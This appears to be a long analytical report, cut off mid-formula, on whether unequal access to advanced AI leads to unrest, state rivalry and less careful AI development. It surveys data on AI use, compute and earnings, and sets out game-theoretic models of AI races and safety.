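# Unequal access to advanced AI as a cause of political unrest, conflict between states and less careful AI development

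## The argument and its terms

Some people, companies and governments can use or build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and others cannot. Many people object to this on grounds of fairness alone. Another worry is that it might anger people whom AI leaves poorer or out of work, and make governments fear that a rival with better AI will soon be able to dominate them. If that anger and fear lead governments and companies to develop AI less carefully, unequal access also becomes a safety problem. Access can also end suddenly. Anthropic, an American developer, switched off two models for all users worldwide to comply with a US order aimed at foreigners, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

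Those two were frontier models, meaning that they were among the most capable AI models in existence at the time. (The label moves. A model that counts as frontier this year will probably not count next year.) Laid out in order, the argument about them has four links:

1. Access to advanced AI is unequal.
2. The inequality produces grievance at home and fear abroad.
3. Grievance and fear turn into unrest, rivalry or war.
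4. Unrest, rivalry and war make AI development less careful.

In this report, careful development means testing, safeguards, outside review, and a willingness to delay or withhold a model that fails its tests. Racing means giving up safety precautions to reach a capability before a rival. This definition is narrower than the one newspapers use, so two competing companies that hurry but still run all their tests are not racing.

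Different writers have made different parts of the argument. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, lists inequality caused by AI and a race that leads to unsafe releases as separate dangers, each with its own definition. In the four-link argument, the first contributes to the second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close to stating the argument for states in one sentence. It says that states left outside a leading AI project might respond by racing, with shortcuts on safety, and by threatening conflict.

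### Using, building and earning

"Access" to AI can mean several things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things people mean by "democratising" AI: wider use of it, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of the profits, and a wider say in its governance. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leading AI country could share with others in nearly the same way, into development resources such as chips and data, the use of finished systems, and money.

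Access can mean using frontier models, building them, or sharing in the income they produce. A say in governance is different because whoever has it can decide who gets the other three. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

A person or country can easily use, build or earn money from advanced AI without doing all three, as these invented cases show. In the first, a translator in Lisbon has a cheap subscription to the best model on the market. She and her competitors use it every day, the price of a translated page falls by four-fifths, and she earns less than before. In the second, a country's leading laboratory trains a frontier model so good at breaking into computers that the laboratory keeps it in-house, and the country's citizens cannot use it. In the third, a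 small oil state buys a tenth of an AI developer. The dividends pay for its schools, but none of its engineers could train a frontier model, and a foreign government could cut its hospitals off from the developer's software at short notice.

Building advanced AI takes far more computing power than using it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. According to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), the rising cost of computing power shuts universities and small organisations out of frontier work and leaves it to a few large firms. Use is also uneven. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), two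 in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with close to 5 per cent in many poor ones.

An export control is a government rule that forbids supplying a technology to foreigners without permission. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and nobody can easily withdraw it. Governments that want more than open-weight models talk of sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state controls itself, so that no foreign government can switch it off.

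These distinctions matter because anger and fear arise from different kinds of unequal access. A translator's grievance is about income, whereas a defence ministry mostly wants to know who can build advanced AI.

### How inequality might lead to carelessness

Within a country, the argument usually starts with jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeats a prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He fears that the displaced workers could form an "underclass", and that wealth could concentrate in Silicon Valley while other places fall behind. People can become resentful even while their own pay rises, if they feel they have less than they are entitled to compared with others. Social scientists call this feeling relative deprivation.

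Some predictions are more serious. Dennis and colleagues mention political polarisation and a backlash against AI. Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* describes the AI race as "pouring gasoline on social unrest". In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into causal chains, one speaker's chain leads from automation to people with no stake in the system, and then to revolution or authoritarian control.

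But these accounts end in political upheaval, which does not by itself make AI development less careful. The domestic argument needs another step, which erratic policy could provide. If a government that fears protests bans a technology and then subsidises it months later, developers could learn to release their models before the rules change again. Companies that expect protests may also become secretive about where their data centres are and what runs in them. And a government short of money and public support might want economic growth from AI quickly enough to stop scrutinising how it is developed.

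The argument about conflict between states starts from the capability gap, which is how far the leading developer or state is ahead of the next one. This gap might persist in AI because AI systems can help design their successors, whereas in many other technologies it closes as others copy the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an early lead could speed up the leader's further progress until others cannot catch up for as long as that growth continues. A government that believes this has reason to fear a rival's lead even before the rival uses it.

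The leading side could promise to leave the other alone, but the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep such a promise. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. The weaker side may then consider a preventive attack, which is intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states in this position have gone to war before. They also give reasons to doubt that a state would launch such an attack over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and the two leading AI states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are also not convinced that China is racing, though they think it may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race spreads.

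The most obvious way such a rivalry could make AI less safe is by rushing its development. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and resources away from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect wartime scarcity and time pressure to have a similar effect, but they say it depends on how much speed or performance is lost by making systems safer and how strongly armed forces prefer predictable systems.

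Secrecy does a different kind of damage because outsiders cannot review a model they do not know exists. Loss of trust matters because a state that slows its AI work alone risks falling behind. Barnett therefore concludes that almost any kind of sustained restraint requires states to check on one another, which is harder when states keep their chips in secret military sites. Sabotage, such as a cyberattack or a strike on a data centre, might delay a dangerous project, but it might equally cause the project to move somewhere inspectors will never visit.

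The two routes can also combine. A civil war that begins with domestic grievances sometimes pulls in outside powers on opposite sides, and Kempkey and colleagues examine this as one path to a larger war.

### Three claims that point the other way

The same facts might support quite different conclusions.

One is that a large lead lets the leader slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to stay well ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver": the leader can spend part of its head start on getting safety right. If so, inequality in the building of frontier models is good for safety, at least while the leader is someone who cares about it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that last part in the American case, and they object that the plan assumes China will watch the lead grow without attacking. Still, the underlying point about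 slack has some support from people who want AI's benefits shared. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap, give the laggard a better chance of winning, and so tempt it into a race that it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing the income could have the opposite effect, because losing the race would then cost less. (The recipients would have to believe that the money will keep coming, which is the commitment problem again.)

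Another claim is that unrest helps bring about safety rules, because an angry public demands more careful AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, lists backlash and regulation among the things that could slow AI down. It cites opinion research in which people support regulation even when it is presented as slowing potential benefits. But people who are angry about wages may get rules that address wages rather than safety. A tax on automation, for example, could slow AI a little without requiring any additional safety tests.

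Access may also spread quickly enough to remove the grievance. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the longer report, concede that market forces may make deliberate sharing redundant. They note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Attempts to restrict a model can also fail. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and that a week later anyone could download them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even a threefold yearly fall would reduce it to one twenty-seventh after three years. But the most advanced models will have improved in the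 meantime, and cheaper access doesn't help the translator in Lisbon, whose problem was that everyone had access to AI.

These claims are in some tension, because if the ability to build frontier models spreads quickly, nobody keeps the large lead that was supposed to allow for caution.

### What evidence can show about a chain

A formal model of an AI race uses mathematics to work out how much care imaginary competitors would take under certain assumptions. Some models include a quantity called enmity, which is how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely. Researchers can use these models to work out whether more enmity leads to less care, but they need other evidence to estimate how much enmity there is between the US and Chinese governments.

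To study cause and effect in the real world, researchers look for a natural experiment, which is a study that uses variation the researcher did not create but which is close to random. Suppose a new loom reached some valleys ten years before others only because a flood had washed out the roads to the rest. If riots broke out only in the early valleys, the loom probably caused them. That finding would be about looms, and whether it carries over to AI is a separate judgement. Researchers often compare places by their exposure, meaning how much of a person's or region's work a technology could perform.

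Surveys are the most direct way to measure grievance, and survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen people different information, can help explain where it comes from. But saying in a survey that you would protest doesn't mean you will. Case records show what a government or company did, often step by step, but not what it would have done in other circumstances. For events that haven't happened, such as a war over AI, the only evidence is expert forecasts and war games, and such a war is hard to forecast. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the path from an AI race to war, and in its model any event could be the trigger.

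Good evidence for one link also supports the whole argument less than it may seem to. To examine a related question, whether smaller wars lead to wars between great powers, Kempkey and colleagues multiply how often smaller wars occur by how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often this escalates and how often efforts to calm things down fail. The same arithmetic applies here. If unequal access is certain and each of the three later links has a 60 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it (the numbers are made up), the whole chain has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Proving one of those links beyond doubt would raise this only to 36 per cent. These probabilities concern only whether each effect exists, and Kempkey and colleagues note that calling an increase likely implies nothing about its size.

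The links in the argument also have to fit together. A survey showing that workers resent AI's effect on their pay does not connect to a model in which states race because they fear a rival's lead, since the model does not include workers' resentment.

A harder problem is that several links in the argument may share one cause. Kempkey and colleagues warn that they risk counting the spread of AI capabilities more than once, and rapid AI progress could raise a similar problem here. It might widen the inequality, frighten governments and hurry developers all at the same time. The four links would then appear in the expected order, even though sharing access more widely would not make developers any less hurried.

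## Measurements of who has advanced AI and who gains from it

The argument's first step, that access to advanced AI is unequal, is the easiest to check because data on users, chips and money already exist. But the size of the gap varies widely with what is counted. Rich countries lead poor ones by a factor of less than two in people who use AI, about fifty in how often they use it, and many thousands in the computers available to run it.

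### Who uses it

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of how many people use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Its latest release covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). *微软报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The United States, home to several leading developers, ranked 21st with 33.0 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent in Singapore.

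Microsoft bases these numbers on anonymised records of activity on its own platforms, not on surveys. It scales the records up and corrects for differences between countries in operating systems, devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes the estimates with a warning that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. An error for a country as large as China could noticeably shift a worldwide average. The measure also counts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

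The gap in how much people use AI is far larger. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that in May 2025 the average internet user in a high-income country visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as one in a low-income country. The ratio was 8 for lower-middle-income countries and 3 for upper-middle-income ones. These figures count visits per internet user, so differences in internet access do not explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from counting only ChatGPT, because its maker, OpenAI, has little presence in China, where other companies dominate.

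Anthropic's data on its own model, Claude, show a similar pattern. The company divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) found in its January *Economic Index* that use was still just as uneven between countries. The gaps between American states, however, were shrinking fast enough for use per person to become equal in two to five years if the trend lasted.

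Some obstacles have little to do with AI itself. Mahler and colleagues calculate that in low-income countries a modest mobile data package costs more than 15 per cent of the average person's total budget. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they need to use AI. Language is another obstacle. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

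UNDP counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. This is consistent with higher rates of use in rich countries, because more than 80 per cent of all people live in developing countries, according to *AI’s Political Impact* (2026), a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). If the shares were exactly 70 and 80 per cent, people in rich countries would be (30 ÷ 20) ÷ (70 ÷ 80), or about 1.7 times, as likely to use AI as people in developing countries. Microsoft's latest figures give a similar ratio of 28.8 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.8, although the two sources draw the line between rich and poor differently. UNDP's figure also means that a worldwide cut-off of a popular model could affect more people in developing countries than in rich ones.

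AI has also spread quickly by historical standards. The World Bank says that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. (This isn't quite a like-for-like comparison. Middle-income countries include Brazil and China, and use in the poorest countries is still very low.)

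### Who can build it

Computing power is much more concentrated than AI use. Mahler and colleagues report that, as of June 2025, high-income countries had 77 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, middle-income countries 23 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many servers as middle-income countries and 20,000 times as many as low-income ones.

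These figures cover all data centres, including those that mostly store email and films, and they show where the machines are but not who controls them. A server in Malaysia may belong to an American company, and a Kenyan start-up can rent one in Virginia. Mahler and colleagues point out that a country can use AI without having its own computing power, because computing power is so easy to trade across borders.

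For training frontier models, the most important comparison is between the United States and China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. Its owner, the Chinese company Huawei, has not said how many chips it contains, so they estimated its computing capacity from satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment. The type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were drawing that power, and converted the total into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

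The result for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. If the Colossus figure is right, the interval for Horinger puts the ratio between 8 and 31, so the Chinese site is far behind even at the low end. Horinger seems to be among China's largest AI data centres, since a search of the country's main data-centre hubs found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

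Single sites can mislead, because a country might spread its chips over many small sites. National totals would be better, and the closest available measure is a comparison of the two countries' main chip designers, Nvidia and Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and find that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They attribute much of the gap to American export controls.

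However, China also has chips that Huawei didn't make. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's working computers at 170 megawatts, so the restricted chips would use nearly nine times as much power. The difference in performance would be even larger, because Nvidia's chips do more computation per watt. Even if the true figure is only half the estimate, comparisons that count only Huawei's chips greatly understate China's computing capacity.

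The World Bank says that a small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres, and that building frontier models is not a realistic goal for most developing countries in the near future.

### How far behind the open models are

A country that cannot train a frontier model can still download an open-weight one, so it matters how good open-weight models are. This is usually measured as a time lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The lag is how much earlier a closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model on some test.

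Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier as of 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Other recent estimates of the lag are a little longer than Kimi's 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI. Its own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person.

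According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When the best open model can manage an eight-hour task, the best closed one can manage a task of about fourteen hours. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months.

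It would be unwise to count on open models catching up with closed ones. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on one popular index and found that it reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't believe the projection. Repeating the exercise on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, which had barely changed over the whole period. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain that a single set of tests is a poor guide because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models. Once both open and closed models score close to full marks on an old test, the gap on that test disappears, whether or not the gap in ability has changed.

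The models are only months apart even though the largest data centres differ by a factor of 14, partly because a given level of capability takes less computing power every year. Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year works out at between 1.4-fold and 3.9-fold over four months, which leaves most of the difference unexplained. Smuggled chips probably account for some of the rest. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also contribute, as may the fact that a developer with a giant data centre uses much of it to serve customers. Having less computing power is still a disadvantage, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of a finished model. A lag measured in test scores doesn't capture either of these advantages.

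The lag is also measured from the day a closed model is released. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of three months is a lag of six months behind the developer.

Open-weight models are cheaper too. Mozilla found that at the start of September 2026, the best one scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. But owning the parameters doesn't free a country from foreign suppliers. *AI's Political Impact* notes that running models at scale requires either a domestic data centre, which uses chips that major powers control, or a commercial cloud provider, which is often based in one of those powers.

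### Who earns from it

Two countries can use AI equally and still earn very unequal amounts from it. Suppose that each has three million people who pay 20 dollars a month for the same model, and that the developer and its data centres are all in one of the two. Customers in the other country send 720 million dollars abroad every year, where it becomes salaries, profits and tax revenue. These customers may still benefit, since a lawyer who saves ten hours a month gains far more than 20 dollars. But their country gains no chip industry or AI developer, and the foreign supplier can raise the price or cut off the service.

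This arrangement is common in AI because a developer pays the huge cost of training a model once, while serving each additional customer costs little. A few developers can therefore supply the world. The World Bank sees this as an advantage for poorer countries, which can adapt existing models without spending billions of dollars on their own. But *AI's Political Impact* argues that global AI companies get more value out of users' data than the users do.

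Anthropic's revenue was 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of 567 million dollars, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A good part of what customers pay for AI thus passes through the developer to the owners of chips and data centres. Microsoft, one of those owners, saw its cloud business grow by 48 per cent in the quarter that ended in September, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). The newspaper also describes a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders, so the companies with the most chips are not doing equally well.

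The American economy as a whole has gained only modestly from AI so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money spent on data centres goes on imports. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". If he is right, most of what people have gained from AI is either paper gains on shares or benefits that GDP doesn't count, such as the lawyer's ten hours.

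Any job losses from AI may fall mainly on countries where many people already use it. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts 14.2 per cent of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make noticeably more productive are much closer, at 18.7 and 16.2 per cent. So for every job it threatens, AI could help about 1.3 jobs in high-income countries and about 3.6 in low- and middle-income countries.

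These are measures of exposure, so they do not show whether any employer has automated a job. They also tend to be less reliable for poor countries. Mahler and colleagues explain that one common index is based on the tasks in American jobs. A clerk in a poor country may do different work under the same job title, often without a computer, so the index may overstate the clerk's exposure.

Most evidence that people have already lost work because of AI concerns the young. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In January, UNDP still put the fall for this age group in highly exposed jobs at about 5 per cent. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in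 exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. If a company stops hiring juniors but keeps everyone else, its youth hiring drops immediately while its headcount hardly changes for years, which is the French pattern. This would also produce a gap like the American one without mass layoffs. The Canadian result is a reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI. If employers are also hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI barely affects, something else is reducing that hiring and could be reducing it in exposed jobs too. AI has probably made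 it harder for some young people to get a first job in exposed occupations, at least in the United States and France. The size of the effect is much less certain, and there is little sign of the broad displacement that Amodei predicts.

AI's effect on pay is even harder to measure. *AI's Political Impact* argues that AI lets dominant employers push wages down and weakens workers' bargaining power. This is a plausible account of how AI could lower wages, but it doesn't measure how far they have fallen.

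### Which gaps are growing

Microsoft's figures now go back far enough to show a trend in use. One report gives the shares for both halves of 2025 (Microsoft, 2026), and the next gives those for the first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
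| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In 2025, AI use grew by 1.8 percentage points in the North and 1.0 in the South. Microsoft wrote that use in the North grew nearly twice as fast, and describes this as a widening divide. Relative to each group's starting level, however, use grew at almost the same rate, by 7.9 per cent in the North and 7.6 per cent in the South, and the ratio between the two has hardly changed since.

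Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the South will catch up. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once nearly everyone who wants the technology has it. If two groups follow the same curve and one starts later, the gap in percentage points widens for years before it closes. The table is consistent with this pattern, but also with one in which the South levels off at a much lower share because people there lack electricity, affordable data packages, or models that work well in their language.

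The computing gap between the United States and China will probably stay large for several years. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Huawei's worst shortage is of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. The effect on models is less certain. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind, about three times the lag that Raschka found for Kimi a week later.

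Forecasts differ on whether AI will widen or narrow income gaps between countries. UNDP fears a repeat of the nineteenth century, which began with almost no income gap between regions and ended with a vast one. The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Both say the outcome depends on whether governments act soon on electricity, connectivity and skills, so they disagree more about which outcome to emphasize than about how AI works. It is too early to test either forecast against national income data.

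Inequality in computing power and in how much people use AI is therefore well established. The gap in the share of people who use AI is growing in percentage points but not much in proportion, and open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the leading models. A lasting split between rich and poor countries, and mass unemployment within the rich ones, are still forecasts. The arguments about conflict between states and about political unrest depend on different measurements. A government that fears a rival's lead can point to a gap in computing power that is visible in satellite images. Workers who believe that AI is making others rich at their expense have much weaker data, though a lack of good data has rarely kept people from getting angry.

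## Formal models of how a race affects safety

A developer or government that falls behind in AI might drop precautions to catch up, or it might decide that it cannot win and take its time. The leader might use its head start to run extra tests, or it might hurry to protect its lead. Several of the formal models built to predict which of these happens extend a short paper from 2013.

### A lead and the enmity it provokes

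*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

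A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let Δ be the capability gap and s the leader's safety. To overtake, the laggard has to give up enough precautions to make up for the gap, so its own safety has to be slightly below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, and because success pays 1, that is also what overtaking is worth. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and pays the laggard 1 − e, so staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The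 laggard is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

The leader sets its level of care at Δ/e, because being more careful would let the laggard overtake it and being less careful would add risk for no benefit. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader chooses 1.

Capability and safety have the same units in this model, so a laggard facing a capability gap of 1 could not overtake the leader even if it dropped every precaution and the leader took them all. Suppose, for illustration, that dropping every precaution would save a developer six months. Raschka measured a lag of about three months for the best open-weight model, which would then be a gap of 0.5. With that gap, the leader would take every precaution if enmity were 0.5 or less, but its safety would be only 0.5 if enmity were 1.

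To get an overall probability of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. This is because the leader's safety then equals its gap over the second-best team, which averages 1/(n + 1) for n teams, or a third for two teams and a sixth for five. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the two-team probability to about 0.42. These numbers come entirely from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners and lowers the risk in every case.

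In these calculations, enmity stays the same however wide the gap is. But if unequal ability to build frontier models frightens the laggard, enmity grows with the gap, and a wider gap improves safety only if it grows proportionally more than enmity does. In an example that isn't from Armstrong and colleagues, a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If the gap then grows by half, to 0.45, safety stays at 0.6 if enmity also grows by half, to 0.75. Safety improves to 0.75 if enmity rises only to 0.6, and falls to 0.5 if enmity rises to 0.9.

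A wider gap reduces safety in this model only if enmity rises by a larger proportion than the gap does, which is a hard condition to meet. Suppose enmity is 0.2 when there is no gap and rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to the gap. Safety is then 0.6 at a gap of 0.3 and 0.75 at a gap of 0.6, so it improves even as enmity rises. The most plausible way for safety to fall is a sudden jump in enmity, for example when a government concludes that its rival will soon be able to dominate it permanently. If enmity jumped from 0.5 to 1 while the gap grew from 0.3 to 0.4, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Enmity cannot rise above 1 in this model, so any further widening of the gap would make the leader safer again.

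### A leader that pauses and a laggard that doesn't

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which two rival states each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. Their decisions depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about the technology. The winner's advantage plays the same role as enmity and also runs from 0 to 1. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.

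In this model, a win by a state that races carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those results only loosely support a single number. The model also treats pausing as perfectly safe, which is generous, because a state that pauses can still win and would then have a superintelligence to control.

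The model has four possible outcomes. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so the result depends on diplomacy. In the fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The model's formulas show how Subversion comes about. With a gap of 0.2, a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states pause or both race. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.38 × 0.15, or about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. Subversion occurs when losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe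 win is good. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause.

The laggard is harder to restrain than the leader because it has little chance of winning unless it races. Racing roughly triples that chance, and the danger arises only if the laggard wins. When the two states are level, a cost of about 1.6 is enough for each to pause if the other does, but at a gap of 0.2 the cost must reach 3.6 before the laggard will pause. A wide gap still reduces the overall risk, because a distant laggard rarely wins. At a gap of 0.3, the risk is less than 3 per cent if the leader pauses while the laggard races. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that a large lead is good for safety, but the leader's caution does not make the laggard cautious.

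*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide over time whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the lagging state is only slightly behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble on winning, and the risk falls if it catches up.

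Sharing the ability to build frontier models could therefore increase the danger between moderate rivals and reduce it between bitter ones. *The IAEA Solution* studies a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology. Sometimes both sides have reason to keep such a deal without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for coming first are high, whether the deal can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

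### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states pause if the catastrophe is bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can.

Two players are each about to deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It turns out safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Whoever deploys first keeps most of the value, and the other player gets a share, S. The payoffs are:

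- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)D

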